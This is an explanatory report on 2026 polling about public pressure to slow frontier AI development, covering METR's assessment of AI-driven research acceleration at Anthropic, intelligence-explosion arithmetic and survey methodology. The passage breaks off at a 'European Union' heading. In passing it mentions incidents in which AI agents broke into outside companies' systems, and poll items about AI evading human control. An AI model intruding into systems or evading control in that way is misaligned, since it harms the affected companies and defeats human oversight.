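# Public opinion as pressure to slow AI development

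## What is meant by public pressure to slow AI?

Public pressure to slow AI is the influence that citizens exert, through polls, votes, protests and local campaigns, on how fast companies develop more capable artificial intelligence. Pollsters in the United States and many other countries find majorities who want advanced AI slowed or regulated. Such a majority does not amount to pressure by itself, because politicians can ignore it if nobody votes on the issue. Even if they pass a law, it may change little in the laboratories. Poll answers, the issues people vote on and government action are separate things, and treating evidence of one as evidence of another causes much confusion.

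### The technology in question

Most of the concern is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does. In 2026 a handful of companies built such systems, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Journalists often use the phrase only for its extreme form. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, for example, uses it to mean an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. "Full recursive self-improvement" is a clearer name for this form, since the milder kind, in which AI speeds up human researchers, is already under way.

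An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Suppose that a new generation of models takes twelve months to build, and that each generation doubles the speed of the research leading to the next. The following generations then take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the endless series adds up to only 12 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 24 months. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if one step of the work stays slow, the speed stops doubling and there is no explosion. Anthropic ran into a slow step of this kind when human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

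Superintelligence is AI that exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, but an intelligence explosion is one way somebody might.

### The acceleration that the public could see

Almost all the evidence about the pace of AI research comes from inside AI companies, which choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, calls these releases patchy and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

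In September 2026, Anthropic published one such figure, estimating that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the estimate to a general readership the same day. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people can reasonably disagree about what it means to lead a piece of research.

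Better evidence arrived on November 5 with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based the assessment on about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Its central estimate, as The Indian Express quoted it, was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. METR's researchers attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself and were confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) did not explain it. Later that month, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) told a general American audience that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

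The estimate has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot recalculate the estimate. Much of the speed-up also appears in models that Anthropic had not released, so someone who looks only at public models could argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi doubted that claim but called it valid. Staff who used the best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a company moving twice as fast, unless the staff estimates are too high or other steps slow the work.

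Acceleration does not prove self-improvement either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Anthropic's assessment changed within three months. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven research, which is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier baseline and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. In August the company judged that AI had made its research much faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's researchers were less sure. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they called it plausible that the mid-July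 models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic had therefore declared that it expected a sustained doubling due to AI, without reporting that it had already observed one. Only a day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model fell short, while calling that assessment uncertain. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a reply to METR that AI was speeding up the research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much"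 (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already crossed its threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she adds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is the same assumption behind the arithmetic of an intelligence explosion.

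### From concern to effect

Public fear slows AI development only if several steps follow in turn, and any of them can fail. People must grow concerned and come to support a particular policy. The issue must then gain salience, which is the weight people give it when they judge politicians or vote, as distinct from the side they take. Those who care must vote on it or organize, a government must make a decision, and that decision must change what developers do.

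People can worry about AI without wanting to stop its development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the risks of AI are serious, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Voters who worry about AI could oppose a pause for the same reasons.

Suppose a voter in Ohio favors a slowdown but chooses her senator based on the price of groceries. The senator will not lose her vote over AI. She is not part of the issue public, the minority who care strongly about an issue, follow it and act on it. People outside that minority often know little about the subject and rely on elite cues, which are signals from parties, leaders or experts about what to think. Her support may therefore fade as soon as her party's leader mocks the idea.

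Electoral pressure exists when politicians expect their position on an issue to win or lose them votes. Even a voter who cares about AI above everything else gives them no reason to expect this if both candidates promise the same thing on AI, or if one party always wins the seat by thirty points. Organized action can sometimes take the place of votes, since forty residents who turn up at a planning meeting are harder to overlook than a poll.

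Voters can also elect sympathetic legislators who then fail to change the law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. To become law, the bill must pass both chambers of Congress and then get either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Each stage is a veto point, a place in the political system where someone can block a decision. Veto points can also help opponents of a technology, who can use courts, licenses, referendums and funding votes to stop it.

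Restraint, in the sense that matters for public pressure, means that a law, a funding decision or a license stops, delays or limits a program because of public opposition. A law can pass and still change little. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to build the next one, but Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, objected that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A delay that nobody can check is an even weaker limit. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one. The delay was also the company's own choice, so it is not restraint in this sense.

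### Regulate, slow, pause, ban, block

Someone who wants the government to "do something about AI" may mean any of five demands, and a single poll question can easily group them together.

Regulating AI means setting rules for how companies build and release it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five proposals by Amodei for a law, three of which are rules of this kind: compulsory risk assessments, compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and outside evaluators with employee-like access. These rules may slow development as a side effect, or may not affect its speed. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that such rules would even make development safe. They argue that nobody can reliably tell what dangers a given model will pose, so case-by-case approval could end up officially endorsing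 risky work.

A slowdown means that companies keep developing AI, but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for capabilities to grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up. A pause means that companies stop until some condition is met, such as Congress passing safety rules. The two are easily confused. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It asked for the ability to pause, which is compatible with Amodei's later refusal to ask for an actual pause.

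A ban means never building the technology. The Sanders–Casar bill demands both a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations exist. The bill goes much further than a slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, illustrates the difference with a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 after Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

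Another kind of demand is to block data centers, the buildings that house the computers on which companies train and run AI. Neighbors may object to them because of electricity bills, water, noise or land. A resident who signs a petition against one may have no opinion about superintelligence, and a company that loses one site can look for another. The demand does have the practical advantage that residents can influence local permit decisions, which can block a project.

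### How to read a poll

A pollster questions a sample to estimate the views of a population, so the first thing to check is how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. A probability panel is a standing group of respondents recruited this way. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who often answer for small payments. Pollsters weight the volunteers' answers so that the mix of age, sex, education and past vote matches the population, but weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. This is a worry for polls about AI, since people who sign up for online surveys may well use AI more than other people do.

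A poll's margin of error covers the chance variation that comes from random sampling, but not careless answers or a slanted question. If a share p of a random sample of n people gives a certain answer, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an even split, that is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 people and 6.2 with a subgroup of 250, such as young Republicans. A comparison between two polls of 1,000 people each has a margin of 4.4 points, so a three-point rise after alarming news may be due to chance. Weighting usually widens all these margins. Opt-in polls do not use random samples, so the formula is not justified for them and any margin the pollster reports depends on a model instead.

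Polls also differ in whom they are meant to represent. A poll of adults shows what the country thinks, while a poll of likely voters gives a better idea of the electoral risk a candidate faces. Pollsters identify likely voters by past turnout or stated intentions, and different rules can produce different results from similar samples.

Groups that want a ban commission polls, and so do companies that want light rules. These polls can be accurate, but a sponsor can choose the questions and publish only the answers that suit it, so a poll published with its full questionnaire deserves more trust than a press release. The questionnaire also shows the framing, meaning the wording and context that can change an answer. For example, the same people may answer yes to "Should the government slow down AI so that humans stay in control?" and no to "Should the government slow down AI even if China takes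 the lead?" When that happens, neither question's percentage is the true level of support, and the gap between them is a rough measure of how many respondents had no settled view.

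## Do Americans want advanced AI slowed, and how firm is that view?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most choose a slower course when offered one. Pollsters found this throughout 2026 using different samples and questions, so there is little doubt about the general direction of opinion. People are far less settled on what to do about it. Support for the same halt can differ by more than forty points depending on the alternative the question offers.

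### The polls of 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from NORC's probability panel from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. It reports that "a quarter" thought the pace was about right, while AP's own story on the poll, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), gives 27%. The higher figure is probably the exact one, since it brings the three answers to 99%.

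People who say AI is developing too fast may still oppose measures to slow it, but readers easily take their answer for a demand. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over think the technology "should be slowed", although the pollsters had asked only how fast it was developing.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters gave respondents four options for what AI companies in the US should do. Of the respondents, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. The Korean journalist 최 reports in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* that the pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from September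 24 to 27.

A week earlier, CBS News and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes them as wanting to slow AI down, with "very few" in favor of stopping it completely. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% chose "too fast" in a May poll by YouGov for The Economist.

Two large surveys, one academic and one nonprofit, predate the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 members of its probability panel in February, and *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation instead of pace, and its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of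 1,330 adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feb 17–23; 5,119 adults; probability panel | Pace of AI | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb 17–Mar 20; 1,330 adult citizens; probability panel | Government regulation of AI | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% | Too little: 77% / 53% |
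| Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | May; opt-in panel | Pace of AI | Too fast 71% | – |
| CBS/YouGov, in CBS News | Sept 16–18; 2,051 adults; opt-in panel | What should happen to AI development | Slow down; "very few" for a complete stop | Little difference by party |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 24–27; 1,202 adults | What US companies should do | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% | – |
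| AP-NORC, in Labow | Sept 24–28; 2,140 adults; probability panel | Pace of AI | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% | Too fast: 76% / 54% |

Sampling error cannot explain these majorities, since NORC reports a margin of error of 2.9 points for its full sample. The Republican figures are less certain. If about 800 of AP-NORC's respondents were Republicans, the margin of error on the 54% figure would be nearly five points after weighting, so the poll alone is not enough to show that most Republicans think AI is moving too fast.

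Wording alone can shift a result by several points. In an Annenberg poll, 65% said the government had done too little. TechRadar reported that around the same time, 74% told Quinnipiac the government should be doing more to regulate AI. The share who want "more regulation" is around seven in ten.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Many more Americans want AI paused than want it banned. Quinnipiac found 30% in favor of stopping AI until someone can evaluate the safety of the systems, while "very few" in the CBS poll chose a complete stop. The results differ because the polls offered different options.

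Other pollsters found far more support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares total more than 100%, so many respondents must have backed both, which the poll allowed. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one option, and many who would have accepted a pause presumably picked the slowdown.

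About two-thirds of Americans accept a pause when a pollster proposes one, but under a third rank it first. Politicians can use the larger share to judge whether a pause would cause an outcry. The smaller share is a better guide to how many people would be disappointed with anything less.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal in September, and Common Dreams reported that over two-thirds agreed with it. Because the proposal combines a pause with a ban, the poll doesn't show how many people want each part. Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of the guardrails that would end the pause.

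The words people choose to describe their feelings about AI fit a preference for slowing it. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

### What moved in AIPI's survey

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, made the most deliberate attempt to test whether people keep such views after hearing an objection. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels on June 10 and 11. On most policy questions, AIPI made respondents choose between two positions and presented each with the strongest objection to it. It also asked about federal oversight in eight ways and showed some wordings to only part of the sample, so that it could compare groups to see how wording affected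 answers.

AIPI defined "mandatory standards" as requiring companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails against the creation of bioweapons and against AI evading human control. Under "no regulation", users alone would be responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. The "ban" would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, so it is a pause in the sense used here.

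| Options | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards, or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Local data centers with AI rules, or without | 73% | 6% | 21% |
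| No local data centers, or centers without AI rules | 57% | 21% | about 22% |
| No local data centers, or centers with AI rules | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for a temporary ban changed most with the alternative offered, falling 42 points from 63% against no regulation to 21% against mandatory standards. AIPI interprets the 63% more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as a call for a ban, which seems right. This also helps explain the other polls on pausing. The Future of Life Institute's "just under two-thirds" is close to AIPI's result when the only alternative was to do nothing, and Quinnipiac's 30% is closer to AIPI's result when a milder restriction was available.

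Opposition to local data centers also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the option to build them came with rules for the AI systems inside. AIPI adds that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data center with guardrails, but those shares appear to come from a question that offered only a center with rules or one without. When voters could also refuse the center, only 47% chose the regulated one, so the higher shares probably overstate support.

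Support for oversight held up better. It ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation, and supporters outnumbered the other side by at least about five to two in every case. That 19-point range is still as large as the fall in opposition to data centers. It partly reflects real differences between the policies and partly reflects wording, and the headline figures don't show how much comes from each.

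One pair of AIPI questions comes closer to a clean test of whether support falls when people are offered an alternative. AIPI asked some respondents whether they supported a formal review process before companies release a model, and 65% did, with 19% against. It also asked people to choose between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a light-touch approach, and support was no lower, with 68% choosing the review and 20% the light touch.

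AIPI's design still favors its own side in places. The option supporting standards mentions preventing bioweapons, which few people will choose against. AIPI lists the risks and costs its questions raised as bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and slower innovation. That list omits falling behind China, the objection that opponents of regulation make most often. AIPI's respondents are also volunteers, who may differ from everyone else. In 2023 AIPI paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were close, but YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, so the comparison cannot show whether they differ.

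### The race with China

Americans want to slow AI but also to stay ahead of China. Most people in the CBS poll thought the US must develop AI faster than China, which CBS gave as one reason they were reluctant to stop AI. Gallup found the same combination in 2025, when 79% of respondents said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, while 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security.

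In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% chose slowing or stopping AI development and 69% said it was important to stay competitive with China. If everyone was asked both questions, at least 46% gave both answers (77 + 69 − 100). The two answers don't necessarily conflict, since these respondents may assume that the US is far enough ahead to slow down and stay competitive, or that China would slow down too. Opponents of a slowdown already argue that neither is true, and these respondents' support could weaken if they came to agree.

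When pollsters make people choose, large majorities put AI safety ahead of innovation or speed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

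These margins overstate support for caution, because the fast option is usually paired with a drawback. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. People who think careful companies can also be quick had no option to choose. The Fox question is fairer because it includes a real benefit of going fast, but it mentions no loss from going slowly. A harder test would be whether people still want a slowdown if it means that China builds the most powerful AI first.

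AP-NORC asked respondents to rate goals one at a time. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Republicans rated competition higher than Democrats did.

### Which danger people have in mind

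A person can favor a slowdown without worrying about machines that improve themselves. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS found the same order. CBS also reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it on other points. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when he spoke to AP, but said his main concern was losing his job.

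This range of worries helps a campaign for a slowdown, because people can support the same measure for different reasons. It also makes the coalition easier to break up, because a government might satisfy many of those who now say "too fast" by retraining workers and punishing misuse, without slowing frontier development.

Concern about extinction depends heavily on the claim people are asked about. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) asked about AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. These results do not contradict each other, because a possible threat and a certain catastrophe are different claims and the summer's incidents came between the two polls. But the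 73% figure does not show that most people believe AI will wipe out humanity.

### People without an opinion

Some people who answer a poll have no opinion on the subject. They make up an answer out of politeness or to finish the survey, and might give a different one next week. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They are likely on subjects people know little about, and in March 2026, 34% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they knew "just some" about AI and 19% said "hardly anything". Americans rate themselves higher on other scales, with 70% calling themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*.

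Some of the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI is moving "too fast" may have been guessing. If 16% of all respondents guessed, and their guesses fell evenly on the three answers, guesses would account for about 5 points of the 64%, and about 59% of adults would still hold a real opinion that AI is moving too fast. That share would drop below half only if more than 42% guessed, which is a lot but not unthinkable, since 53% claim little knowledge of AI. Guesses may not fall evenly, however. After a summer of alarming news, a person without an opinion may find "too fast" the easiest answer.

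Pew's poll gives some reassurance that the majority for "too fast" does not depend on people without a view. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, but 63% still said "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's 64%. The other answers were less common in Pew's poll than in AP-NORC's, at 19% against 27% for the right pace and 2% against 8% for too slowly. If opinion was the same in February and September, people without a view mostly choose one of those two answers when they can't opt out. If concern rose over the summer, the comparison is weaker evidence.

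People are more often unsure when asked about policy. In AIPI's survey, 20% could not choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, compared with 13% or 14% when standards were an option. Some of the 20% surely had a view and found neither option acceptable. Still, many people have no firm opinion on a slowdown itself. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% called slowing AI a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing, and about a third were unsure or gave no answer.

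The direct test for non-attitudes is to ask the same people the same question again a few weeks later. A fresh sample is no substitute, because the total can stay at 64% while many people change their minds in opposite directions.

### The tendency to agree

AIPI's highest figures come from agree-or-disagree questions, which are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. This tendency is especially common among respondents who are tired, hurried or unfamiliar with the topic. In AIPI's questions, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

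YouGov's question about everyone dying helps estimate how much of this agreement is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. People who always agree must also have agreed with Yudkowsky's statement, so at most 22% of that sample agreed automatically. If a share a always agrees and a share t of the others truly agrees, the poll will show a + (1 − a)t. With a at 22%, between 77% and 82% of the others truly agree with AIPI's three statements. This estimate is rough because AIPI and YouGov polled different people, and someone may agree automatically with a mild statement but not an extreme one. Still, acquiescence would have to be far more common than 22% to threaten these majorities.

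A more serious weakness is that the statements are so easy to agree with. Hardly anyone has a reason to oppose an off switch, and the question mentions no drawback to having one. AIPI also did not specify how the switch would work, so people who wanted a legal power to order a shutdown and people who imagined a physical button all counted as agreeing. Agreement is more informative when the question includes a drawback. Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favor and 9% against.

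### What has changed since 2023

Most Americans already wanted AI development slowed before the warnings about AI that improves itself. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for AIPI, 72% preferred to slow the development of AI and 8% preferred to speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* contrasted this result with the views of industry leaders at the time, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who argued that Americans would be foolish to slow his company down.

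Since then, AI has advanced enormously and several of the field's leaders, including Altman, have begun to ask for a slower pace. Public opinion on the pace has moved much less. None of the polls above repeated the 2023 question word for word, so an exact comparison is impossible, but the recent figures of 63% to 71% for "too fast" do not look like a rise from 72%. General worry grew somewhat. In December 2025, Fox found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Quinnipiac's respondents felt no better informed, with 45% saying in March 2026 that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier.

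The public wanted a slowdown when Anthropic and OpenAI were against one, so it did not adopt the view from them. That counts as evidence that the view is sincere, but people can sincerely hold a preference for years without caring much about it.

### Party, age and trust

Democrats and Republicans differ most when asked to judge how things are going. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on whether AI is moving too fast, and Annenberg found a 24-point gap on whether the government has done too little. Both polls were taken under a Republican president who opposes regulation, so some Republicans may have taken the questions as being about him. AIPI asked about principles and found small gaps: five points on the off switch, five on mandatory standards, and one on not building smarter-than-human AI before companies can control it. Among the measures AIPI tested, the parties were furthest apart on export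 controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favored.

Young adults were more cautious about AI than older adults in AP-NORC's and Fox's polls, but older adults were more cautious in three others. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 71% of all adults. AIPI found that 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In Axios's poll with Harris, 91% of Baby Boomers favored going slowly, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of Millennials, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

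The sampling method may explain the disagreement. AP-NORC and Fox drew their respondents at random, while AIPI, YouGov and Harris relied on online volunteers, who probably include too many AI users, perhaps especially among the young. The disagreement could also be due to chance. AP-NORC found a ten-point difference between age groups, and if it had about 400 respondents in each, the margin of error on that difference would be about nine points. Neither version of the age gap is reliable enough for a politician to build a strategy on.

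Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with it, and 67% disapproved. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, and more people answered "about the same" on AI regulation (24%) than on any other area. AI regulation also had the smallest partisan gap, though it was still 65 points, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying she would have done better.

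Voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox poll, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two hypothetical candidates, about seven in ten preferred the one who wanted stricter AI guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The candidates differed only on AI, so the result doesn't show how much the issue would matter in a real election.

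Few people trust either party on AI, so a strong cue from political leaders could still shift opinion. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, sees "real potential rewards" for whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach. Opinion could also shift against a slowdown if a popular leader opposed one. But after Trump publicly rejected calls for a slowdown, 54% of Republicans still said in late September that AI was developing too fast.

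## Do people in other countries want the same?

People in Canada and the larger countries of Western Europe are about as likely as Americans to support a pause, and far more of them want regulation. People in much of Asia feel more positive about AI. The large surveys that cover Asia report feelings, trust and views on rules, but not how many people there would support a slowdown.

On September 23, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported a Gallup finding that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries. The same day, topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek report on a poll for POLITICO, described fear of AI spreading through the West, with pluralities in six countries in favor of a pause. Readers can easily confuse the two subjects, but Gallup asked how people feel about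 AI and POLITICO asked what should happen to it. Both reports can be right, because someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still want its makers to stop building stronger ones.

### A pause in six Western countries

The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain for POLITICO from September 13 to 15. Respondents chose between the view that AI is already advanced enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, and the view that development should continue because of its benefits. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% chose the pause and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to continue, according to the Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Support for a pause was highest in the UK and lowest in Germany.

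In all six countries, more people support a pause than support continuing. The gap is at least 5.3 points in each, and its margin of error is about 4 points if the samples behave like random ones. Support for a pause is highest in Britain, at 50.8%, but that is too close to half to establish a majority there or in any of the other five.

Public First didn't say what would end the pause, so some respondents may have been thinking of a permanent stop. It also didn't offer a milder option, which might well have attracted many of the pause's supporters, as one did in the AI Policy Institute's American survey.

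POLITICO asked about the objection that a cautious country will fall behind. In several of the six countries, more people accepted falling behind than rejected it, provided that their country moved more responsibly and safely. Europeans would give up less than Americans by accepting this, because Europe doesn't have a lead to lose. As topontiki.gr points out, the EU has almost no developers of frontier models, with France's Mistral the main candidate. In the US, nearly half of Trump voters said the country must not lose ground even if it has to take risks.

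In each country, between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought this almost certain and 25.8% called the risk moderate. The moderate group is a large part of the 55% to 65%, and people who are unsure tend to choose a middle option.

### The United Kingdom

Another British poll also found support for a halt. Opinium surveyed UK adults for the radio station LBC in September, and LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37% wanted companies to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, while 18% wanted development to stop altogether. The combined 55% is close to the 51% in POLITICO's poll, but two-thirds of that group would let development resume once the safeguards exist. A larger share, 69%, wanted more regulation, and 6% wanted less. At least 14% therefore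 wanted more regulation but neither a pause nor a permanent stop.

Almost a quarter of Opinium's respondents said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the recent warnings, and most of these had only cut down. Using a helpful tool less is a sacrifice, so an actual drop in use would be better evidence of concern than an opinion given to a pollster. But these are self-reports, and people often misjudge how much they use a product and why they changed a habit.

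A poll published in October gives a milder picture. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* reports that 84% of 2,000 British adults "fear" handing too much control to AI agents, but that figure includes people who would give AI "moderate" access to their lives, which hardly counts as fear. In the same survey, by the firm Censuswide, only 19% considered AI a "threat to humanity", while nearly two-thirds of Britons in POLITICO's poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. As in the American polls on extinction, far more people agreed with the milder claim.

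In May, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people in the UK worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Elena Simperl, who directs the college's AI institute, concluded that "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better (quoted in Greenberg, *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). But the headline findings are about jobs and the economy, and people can fear unemployment without having any view on how fast laboratories should work. Opinium and Public First asked directly about a pause, and did so after the summer's incidents, so their results are the better guide to opinion on pace.

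People were worried about jobs before the summer's news. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights' *UK Compass*, a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults, found that 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

### The European Union

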